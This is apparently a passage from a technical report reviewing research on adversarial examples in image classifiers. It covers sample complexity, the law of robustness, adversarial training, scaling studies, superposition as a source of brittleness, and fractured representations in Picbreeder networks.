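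*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a method based on the distances between points classifies the two spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, from a modest amount of data. Random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, and points on the outer sphere are farther from one another, so linking all pairs closer than a suitable threshold connects only the points on the inner sphere. A small perturbation does not change the links.

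The spheres may also be a poor model of images. Points on a sphere vary equally in all directions, whereas handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than others. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows errors about five times as far away as the network's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that the sphere result probably does not by itself explain practical adversarial examples.

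### Learning robustly takes more examples

Even when a robust classifier exists, a learner may need many more examples to find it than to find an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two classes with normally distributed inputs. The classes are centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, where $\theta$ has length $\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, and the noise has a standard deviation of at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

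In an example with 10,000 dimensions, every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 in each dimension. The simplest learner takes one training example, multiplies it by its label and uses the result as its weights. Each weight is the correct value plus an error of typical size 5. On new examples these errors largely cancel out, and the classifier is about 99.99% accurate.

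An attacker can make the errors in the weights add up. Changing each input number by 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. The errors make that sum about four times as large as it should be, so accuracy under attack is only about 47%. Averaging four training examples halves these errors and raises accuracy under attack to more than 99.9%.

The number of examples needed for robustness grows with the input dimension $d$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest change allowed in each input number. Schmidt and colleagues proved that when one example is enough for accuracy, a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples are enough for robustness. They also proved that, at the highest noise level, with fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, no learning algorithm does much better than chance under attack, whatever its architecture or optimiser.

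The limit depends on the data, though. In a second distribution, each input number is 1 or −1 and agrees with the class only slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each number to 1 or −1 erases any perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs no extra examples. Most pixels in MNIST digits are almost black or white, and adding a similar rounding layer gave nearly the best robustness then known against changes of up to 0.1. CIFAR-10 photographs have many intermediate values, so rounding would destroy much of their content.

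### Smooth interpolation takes more parameters

Robustness may also require a larger network. A function's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the fastest rate at which its output can change as its input moves, so a network with a small $L$ cannot change its score much under a small perturbation. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate $L$ to the number of training examples $n$, the input dimension $d$ and the number of weights $p$. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

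1. The function changes smoothly with its weights, and the weights are not astronomically large.
2. The inputs come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Under isoperimetry, any slowly changing function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Uniform distributions on spheres have this property.
3. The labels contain some noise that the inputs do not predict, and the function fits the training data more closely than the noise level, so it partly memorises the noise.

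With high probability, every such function then has

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise. Merely fitting $n$ examples takes about $n$ weights, but fitting them with an $L$ of about 1 takes about $nd$.

The proof is a counting argument. If the labels are random, any given function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits all of them with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ weights can compute roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions, so probably none of them fits unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

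Applying the law to real images requires guessing their effective dimension, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke call their estimates for MNIST and ImageNet highly speculative. The table shows the number of weights needed for $L \approx 1$, ignoring constants.

| Data | Examples | Assumed dimension | Weights needed | Networks trained for robustness |
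|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 15 to 150 | 0.9 to 9 million | Robust accuracy of about 90% at 0.2 million weights, 95% at 3 million |
| ImageNet | 14 million | 2,000 | 28 billion | 0.1 to 1 billion weights in 2021 |
| ImageNet | 14 million | 40 | 560 million | 0.1 to 1 billion weights in 2021 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 (every pixel value) | 154 million | Robust accuracy of about 47% at both 48 million and 193 million weights |

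Bubeck and Sellke use estimates like the first one for ImageNet to suggest that networks may have been too small to be robust. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would make some of the networks already large enough. They warn that such estimates of effective dimension may be too low for this purpose, because data spread over a small region behave as if they had more dimensions.

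CIFAR-10 gives a clearer test because existing networks have more weights than the law requires, even at the highest possible dimension. The figures in the table come from the adversarially trained wide networks in the earlier comparison of SGD with Muon. The larger network has more weights than the law requires, yet its best accuracy under attack was no higher than that of a network a quarter of its size. This is consistent with the law, which gives only a necessary condition, but it suggests that something other than the number of weights limited robustness there.

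Enough weights make a smooth solution possible, but that does not make training find it. The solution that Bubeck and Sellke construct places a separate smooth bump around each training example, so it is close to a lookup table. There is no evident reason why gradient descent would find it, and on nearly orthogonal data, gradient flow provably reaches non-robust networks at any width.

The law also depends on assumptions about the data and training. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), about $n$ weights may be enough for robust interpolation on more general distributions. The law does not apply if training stops before the network fits the label noise.

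### Adversarial training

All of these results leave room for networks much more robust than those that ordinary training produces. Adversarial training looks for them by changing the objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner maximisation finds the worst perturbation $\delta_i$ of each training example that changes no input number by more than $\varepsilon$. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on these perturbed examples. For a deep network, the inner problem has no exact solution that is practical to compute, so each update approximates it:

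1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of each image in the batch.
2. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original, move it back to that limit.
4. Repeat these steps several times, then update the weights with the gradient at the perturbed images.

With ten rounds of the attack, each weight update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one.

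Adversarial training also changes how SGD behaves. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) studies linear regression with noiseless targets. In ordinary training, every example's gradient vanishes at the solution, so SGD with a suitable constant learning rate can approach it steadily. If an attacker can move each input by a distance of up to $\delta$, the worst-case error on an example is $|r| + \delta\|w\|$, where $r$ is the ordinary error and $w$ is the weight vector. Even an example with $r = 0$ then has a loss, and its gradient keeps changing the weights. Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress in this setting.

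Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide ResNet adversarially on CIFAR-10, and it classified nearly all the training images correctly under attack. On test images, its accuracy under attack was 47%, the best published result at the time. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, compared with about 95% for a normally trained network. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was around 90%, with little difference between training and test images.

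The gap on CIFAR-10 tends to grow late in training, because error on attacked test images first falls and then rises, while error on attacked training images keeps falling. Researchers call this robust overfitting, and stopping early reduces it. Bubeck and Sellke point out that this benefit agrees with their law, since early stopping can prevent a network from fitting the noise. Ordinary training also fits the training set completely, but usually with much less harm to accuracy on new images.

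### When implicit bias works against robust training

One reason for the difference may be that the implicit bias of gradient descent does not suit the attack. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, studied this for linear classifiers. For an attacker who can change each input number by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst-case score of an example is

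$$y\,(w \cdot x) - \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$$

The attack is therefore weak when the sum of the absolute weights is small. But adversarial training by gradient descent reaches the weight vector with the smallest Euclidean length that gives every attacked training example a score of at least 1.

After ordinary gradient descent, an attacker had to change each number in the earlier positive example, $(2, 1)$, by 1.67 to reach the boundary. With adversarial training at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the shortest suitable vector is $(0.6, 0.2)$, which raises the required change to 1.75. Gradient descent still does not reach the most robust solution, which is the vector with the smallest absolute sum, about $(0.67, 0)$, and would raise the required change to 2.

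On new examples, the difference can be much larger. Suppose that only 4 of 10,000 input numbers determine the label and that only about 4 numbers in each input are large. Tsilivis and colleagues derive error bounds in which the attack adds a term proportional to $4\varepsilon$ for solutions with a small absolute sum and to $\sqrt{4 \times 10{,}000}\,\varepsilon = 200\varepsilon$ for solutions with a small Euclidean length. Without an attack, the two bounds are similar. Simulations on synthetic data agreed with these predictions.

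Changing the optimiser or the architecture can remove the disadvantage. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, favours weights whose absolute values have a small sum, as does gradient descent on the diagonal linear networks described earlier. But the Euclidean preference works better when many input numbers determine the label and only a few of them are nonzero in each input. In experiments with deep networks on images, the choice of algorithm affected robustness more as the allowed perturbation grew.

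### How far the protection carries over

Adversarial training protects mainly against perturbations like those used in training. Ford and colleagues compared an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network was more accurate on noisy and blurred images, but less accurate on images with artificial fog or altered contrast. At the most severe contrast change, its accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network.

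A flat decision boundary explains why protection against small perturbations goes together with protection against noise, because both depend on an image's distance to the boundary. A contrast change moves an image a long way in one direction, so modestly increasing its distance to the boundary may not help. Adversarial training may even remove features that the contrast change would have left intact.

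Training on visibly altered images also protects against only some new alterations. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on photographs covered by semi-transparent geometric patterns. The networks became more robust to patterns with new shapes and rotations, but not to patterns in new colours.

### More data, larger models and longer reasoning

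If robust learning needs more examples, very large training sets might provide robustness without a special objective. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models that developers had trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after a change. The changes included colour shifts, geometric patterns, common corruptions and artistic styles. Averaged over all of them, the best fit for the success rate $A$, in percent, was

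$$A = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} N$$

where $N$ is the number of training images. Ten times as much data therefore went with a success rate 3.16 points lower. But models trained on more data also tended to be larger. With the number of weights $P$ included, the fit became

$$A = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} N - 12.53\,\log_{10} P$$

Ten times as much data now lowers the success rate by less than half a point, while ten times as many weights lower it by 12.5 points. According to this formula, lowering it by 10 points requires about 6.3 times as many weights.

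The models also differed in architecture, objective and data quality, so model size and the amount of data alone may not explain these rates. The most robust model, a version of DINOv2, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and its success rate of 10.3% was slightly better than those of models trained on about 155 times as many. The rates also do not apply to worst-case perturbations, because none of the changes used the models' gradients.

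To make networks robust to worst-case perturbations, developers have combined adversarial training with very large amounts of synthetic data. Zimmerli and colleagues describe a 2024 scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues, in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with model and dataset size but levelled off near 90%. Part of the remaining error came from adversarial images that also fool people, so 100% is not a sensible target at this perturbation size. The study also suggests that scaling up existing methods is a highly inefficient way to approach the plateau.

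Another option is to use more computation when running the model. Some language models resist text attacks better when they reason for longer, but this helps much less against image attacks. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) found that extra computation made models that accept images more robust mainly if they had already had adversarial training. They argue that a model must represent an attacked image well enough to follow the instructions it was given before longer reasoning can help.

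### How much of the gap closes

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues reported 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, which closes about half of the gap between an ordinary network's clean accuracy and its near-zero accuracy under attack. Adversarial training in the 2026 replication reached 61.6%, closing about two-thirds. Ordinary training with a different optimiser has come nowhere near this, so the training objective affects worst-case robustness much more than the optimiser does. The gap seems harder to close on ImageNet, where the best network in the small pilot described earlier reached only 20.2% under attack.

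In 2018, the network trained on CIFAR-10 resisted attacks on nearly all of its training images, so most of its remaining error under attack was a failure to generalise. Approximating the worst-case loss on those images more closely could therefore have helped little. Further progress had to come from more data or from a bias towards solutions that stay robust on new images.

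## How trained networks store features and where that leaves them fragile

Two networks can give the same outputs on the training data but be organised differently inside, which may affect how easily they fail. One explanation of adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Experiments on toy networks give good evidence that superposition is one cause of adversarial examples, but there is little evidence that it is the main cause in real networks. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis instead concerns how networks learn and handle unfamiliar inputs, and its central experiment compares networks that draw only three images.

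### How features can share dimensions

Each layer of a network represents an input as a list of numbers. Researchers often assume that a feature, such as the presence of fur, corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. Let $a_i$ be the activity of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1. Measuring the list along direction $v_j$ then gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

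The sum is interference from the other features. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but $d$ dimensions allow only $d$ such directions. ResNet-18, for instance, scores 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers.

Overlap does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that most are inactive on any given input. Suppose a feature's readout overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, and each of those has an activation of 1 on a random 4% of inputs and 0 on the rest. On average, two of them are active and disturb the readout by 0.2, which a threshold can filter out. A disturbance of 1.0, as large as the feature itself, would require ten to be active at once, which happens on about one input in 40,000.

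An attacker can produce the same disturbance by raising all 50 features by 0.2, since $50 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 1.0$. This change has the same Euclidean length (about 1.41) as switching two features fully on, but five times the effect on the readout.

The overlap helps an attacker more when the limit applies to each feature separately than when it applies to the overall length of the change. An attacker who changes only the feature itself needs a change of length 1 to move the readout by 1.0. Changing the other 50 features as well reduces the required length only to $1/\sqrt{1 + 50 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.82$. If the limit applies to each feature separately, the required change per feature falls from 1 to $1/(1 + 50 \times 0.1) \approx 0.17$.

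By the same calculation, when $M$ features are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, overlap reduces the Euclidean change an attack needs by a factor of $\sqrt{M/d}$. Five features per dimension reduce it by a factor of about 2.2, and a tenfold reduction takes 100 features per dimension. This assumes that all features are equally easy to change and that there are no thresholds.

### Varying superposition in toy networks

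Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis tested this link in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Networks trained on sparser features stored more features per dimension, and small perturbations disrupted their reconstructions more. In one range of sparsity, however, features formed pairs with opposite directions, and vulnerability temporarily dropped.

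Changing the sparsity also changes the data, so Gorton and Lewis ran the experiment in the other direction as well, training new networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs at each level of sparsity. These networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. But they were more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

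*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) used a classification task instead. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the class with the most total evidence is correct. This rule let the researchers check that a perturbation had not changed the correct answer. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The table shows accuracy under attack as the researchers packed more classes into each dimension.

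| Hidden layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

These figures may also include mistakes on unattacked inputs, which could explain why accuracy is below 100% even with one class per dimension. The number of classes rises along each row, but having more classes does not explain the loss of robustness. A network with ten classes in five dimensions was 87.2% accurate under attack, compared with 11.1% for one with eight classes in two dimensions.

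### Why an attack on one network can fool another

In this task, the most efficient way to make a network choose class $t$ over class $s$ is to change the evidence for each class $c$ in proportion to

$$w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$$

where $w_c$ is the direction the network uses to read class $c$. A class that is neither the source nor the target can therefore be part of the attack if its direction overlaps with the difference between the other two. The perturbations that a standard gradient attack found closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

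The formula also shows when an attack should transfer. Suppose networks A and B both read class 1 along $(1, 0)$ and class 2 along $(0, 1)$, but A reads class 3 along $(0.71, 0.71)$ and B reads it along $(0.71, -0.71)$. The best attack to make A choose class 2 over class 1 lowers the evidence for class 1 by one unit, raises it for class 2 by one unit, and leaves it unchanged for class 3. The best attack on B makes the same changes to classes 1 and 2 but also lowers the evidence for class 3 by 1.41 units. The attack on B raises class 2's score relative to class 1's by 4 in B, but by only 2 in A.

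If the directions in two networks differ only by a rotation, their overlaps are the same, and so is the best attack. Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations in the data can make networks similar in this way. When the evidence for each class varied independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the classes in pairs raised the rate to 33%. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, nearly all the networks learned the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

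Image classifiers trained from different random starts also had similar overlaps, with related classes such as cat and dog close together. But the similarity disappeared when the researchers started from a transformer pretrained on ImageNet. After fine-tuning, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and its class directions were about equally spaced, in an order that varied between runs. If overlap between classes is the main reason attacks transfer, they should transfer much less between these networks. The researchers haven't tested this, because they measured transfer only in the toy networks.

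### One cause or the main cause

The toy experiments show that superposition can cause adversarial examples, but not that it causes most of them in real networks. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient, not necessary. A small perturbation reverses the answers of a linear classifier that averages 10,000 weak features, even though the classifier has no hidden layer in which features could overlap. Overlap is also hard to separate from other explanations. For example, the network that averaged eight cluster centres in a single unit was brittle because features shared a direction, although the input had more than enough dimensions to keep them separate.

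Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. They argue that it could explain why robust networks tend to be less accurate, since storing fewer features reduces a network's capacity. It could also explain why networks learn useful features from adversarial images with the wrong labels, if the perturbations are made of overlapping useful features. These explanations are plausible, but the non-robust features account also explains both findings.

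Stevinson and colleagues tested vision transformers by adding a narrow layer just before the output. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, widening this layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12. They used these directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the source and target. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten.

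This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it partly follows from the architecture. The class scores are a linear function of the narrow layer's activations, so when a small attack shifts those activations, each score changes by the dot product of the shift and that class's direction. Because the layer has only two dimensions, any shift that raises the target class's score relative to the source class's is likely to match the prediction fairly well.

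Robust accuracy, the more important test, hardly changed. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.008, accuracy was 11.5% at the narrowest width and 13.8% at the widest. Stevinson and colleagues argue that this rules out reduced capacity as the explanation, because accuracy on clean and corrupted images did fall as the layer narrowed. But the small change in robust accuracy also counts against overlap between classes as the main cause. The widest network had about a fifth as much overlap as the narrowest, yet it kept only about 15% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 20% for the narrowest. The attack may have exploited superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control.

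To study larger networks, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time. They compared versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, either normally or adversarially. The more robust the network, the more accurately the autoencoders reconstructed its activity. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they cannot think of another explanation. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, which leaves less to reconstruct. The network might then be more robust because of which features it discarded, rather than because the remaining ones overlap less.

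They also found that a strong attack increased the number of active features in the network's last stage from about 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. A weaker attack, which takes a single gradient step, raised it only to 128.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between showing that a layer represents a feature as a direction and showing that the network uses that direction to produce its output. Reconstruction error and counts of active features do not show that the network uses the direction. To establish that superposition is the main cause of brittleness, researchers would have to reduce superposition in a real network, without changing the data or the objective, and find that most of the brittleness disappeared. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no way to do this.

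### Fractured and entangled representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines a different problem, which can arise even when a network makes no errors. The paper compares networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so one image shows its whole behaviour. Plotting each hidden unit's activity at every position gives further images, which show how the network builds up the picture.

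Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures. Visitors saw 15 images, picked the ones they liked, and then chose again from altered versions of those. The networks started small and gained units and connections over time. Visitors did not need a target in mind, and published images became starting points for others. Kumar and colleagues took three of the results: a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

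The researchers rewrote each evolved network as an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it to reproduce the evolved network's picture. They call this training SGD, but each gradient used all $256 \times 256 = 65{,}536$ pixels, which makes it full-batch gradient descent in this report's terms. Batch noise therefore cannot explain the result.

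The trained networks reproduced the pictures almost perfectly, but their hidden units looked very different from those in the evolved networks. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and later units built on it, whereas in the trained one the two sides did not match until the output.

Changing a single weight in the evolved skull network sometimes opened the mouth or made an eye wink, and the picture usually still looked like a skull. In the trained skull network, changing a weight distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem around the top of the apple, while weights that changed the apple's size in the trained network also changed the stem.

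Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if a network handles one idea with several separate mechanisms, such as computing a butterfly's left and right wings separately. They call it entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, such as the size of an apple and its stem. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce both.

A function with one input shows why fracturing could matter later. Two networks both compute $2|x|$. The first computes $|x|$ and multiplies it by a weight of 2. The second has separate weights for the two sides:

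$$2\max(0, x) + 2\max(0, -x)$$

The two networks give identical outputs for every input. If both are then trained on a new example, $x = 1$ with target 3, the first learns a weight of 3, so its output at $x = -1$ also rises to 3. In the second, only the weight for positive inputs changes, so its output at $x = -1$ remains 2. If the symmetry is real, only the first network generalises correctly from the new example.

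### Whether the comparison says much about large models

Kumar and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the disorganisation in the trained networks. It persisted when the networks used only ReLU units, and when the researchers varied random combinations of weights instead of single weights. The second check matters because an organised representation can look disorganised if its features don't line up with individual units.

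The history of the evolved networks is a more serious problem for the comparison. Picbreeder produced new images by randomly changing networks, and people kept the images they liked. A network that gave ugly results whenever its weights changed would have had few successful descendants. Selection therefore favoured networks that respond well to changes in their weights, which is close to what the weight experiments measure. Gradient descent did not select for this, because its loss depended only on matching the pixels.

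The choice of pictures also favoured the evolved networks, because an evolved network had already produced each one in an orderly way and the trained network's architecture was derived from that solution. The sample was small, with only three pictures chosen from the thousands on Picbreeder. Kumar and colleagues judged how organised the networks were by eye.

The fixed objective may explain the results more than gradient descent does. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce particular images without people guiding it. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals, which suggests a less efficient organisation.

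Training on a single picture also does little to push a network towards a general rule. The network can match every pixel of one skull without learning that skulls are symmetrical, whereas a network trained on many skulls could fit them more simply by learning the symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might have this effect, but they did not test it. Gradient descent does sometimes learn shared structure. In the linear routing task discussed earlier, it learned a rule shared by many pairings, while the simplified Muon lost that structure.

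The evidence from large models is suggestive but mostly indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at chosen positions in a list, but failed in three attempts to do the same with words in a sentence. These results come from a few prompts to models that have since been replaced. A model could also have one general procedure for counting or replacing items and fail at another step, such as identifying the words to replace.

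Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. The transformer had learned many narrow rules where a person would learn one general rule. One of these rules applied only after a move to a particular square when two nearby squares were occupied. This is a clear example of fracturing in a transformer, but it does not show how common the problem is in large language models or how much it harms them.

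More recent work could help separate these effects. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) recreates Picbreeder with vision-language models to find out whether artificial agents can make this kind of open-ended discovery. Networks evolved this way would provide more pictures for comparison. Researchers could also vary how the agents choose images and measure the effect on the networks' organisation. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) tests whether networks that do equally well on one task can reuse what they learned on new tasks. This is closer to the practical concern than whether their hidden units look tidy.

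### What the two explanations predict

The superposition explanation predicts that reducing overlap between features should make a network more robust to attacks, even if its clean accuracy stays the same. Fracturing by itself leads to no such prediction. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes how networks can agree on observed data but disagree when someone intervenes on their internal representations. But attackers change a network's input, and two networks that give the same output for every input have the same adversarial examples. Fractured representations could therefore make a network easier to attack only if they changed its outputs on inputs that training did not cover.

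If superposition explains why attacks transfer, attacks should transfer best between networks whose features overlap in the same way. Kumar and colleagues make no specific prediction about transfer, but if how a network fractures depends on its random start, separately trained networks should often fail on different inputs. That would fit the large differences between the 50 copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs, but so would many other explanations.

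Both accounts suggest that networks should have trouble with further learning. With superposition, strengthening one feature may disturb others that share its dimensions, so the network could get worse at tasks it had already learned. A network with fractured representations may fail to apply what it learns to other cases where the same rule holds.

Kumar and colleagues did not train their networks further, but researchers could use the two skull networks to test the hypothesis. They could widen the mouth in the skull picture, train both networks on the left half of the new picture, and see whether the right half changes to match. If the hypothesis is right, it will change in the evolved network but not in the one trained by gradient descent.
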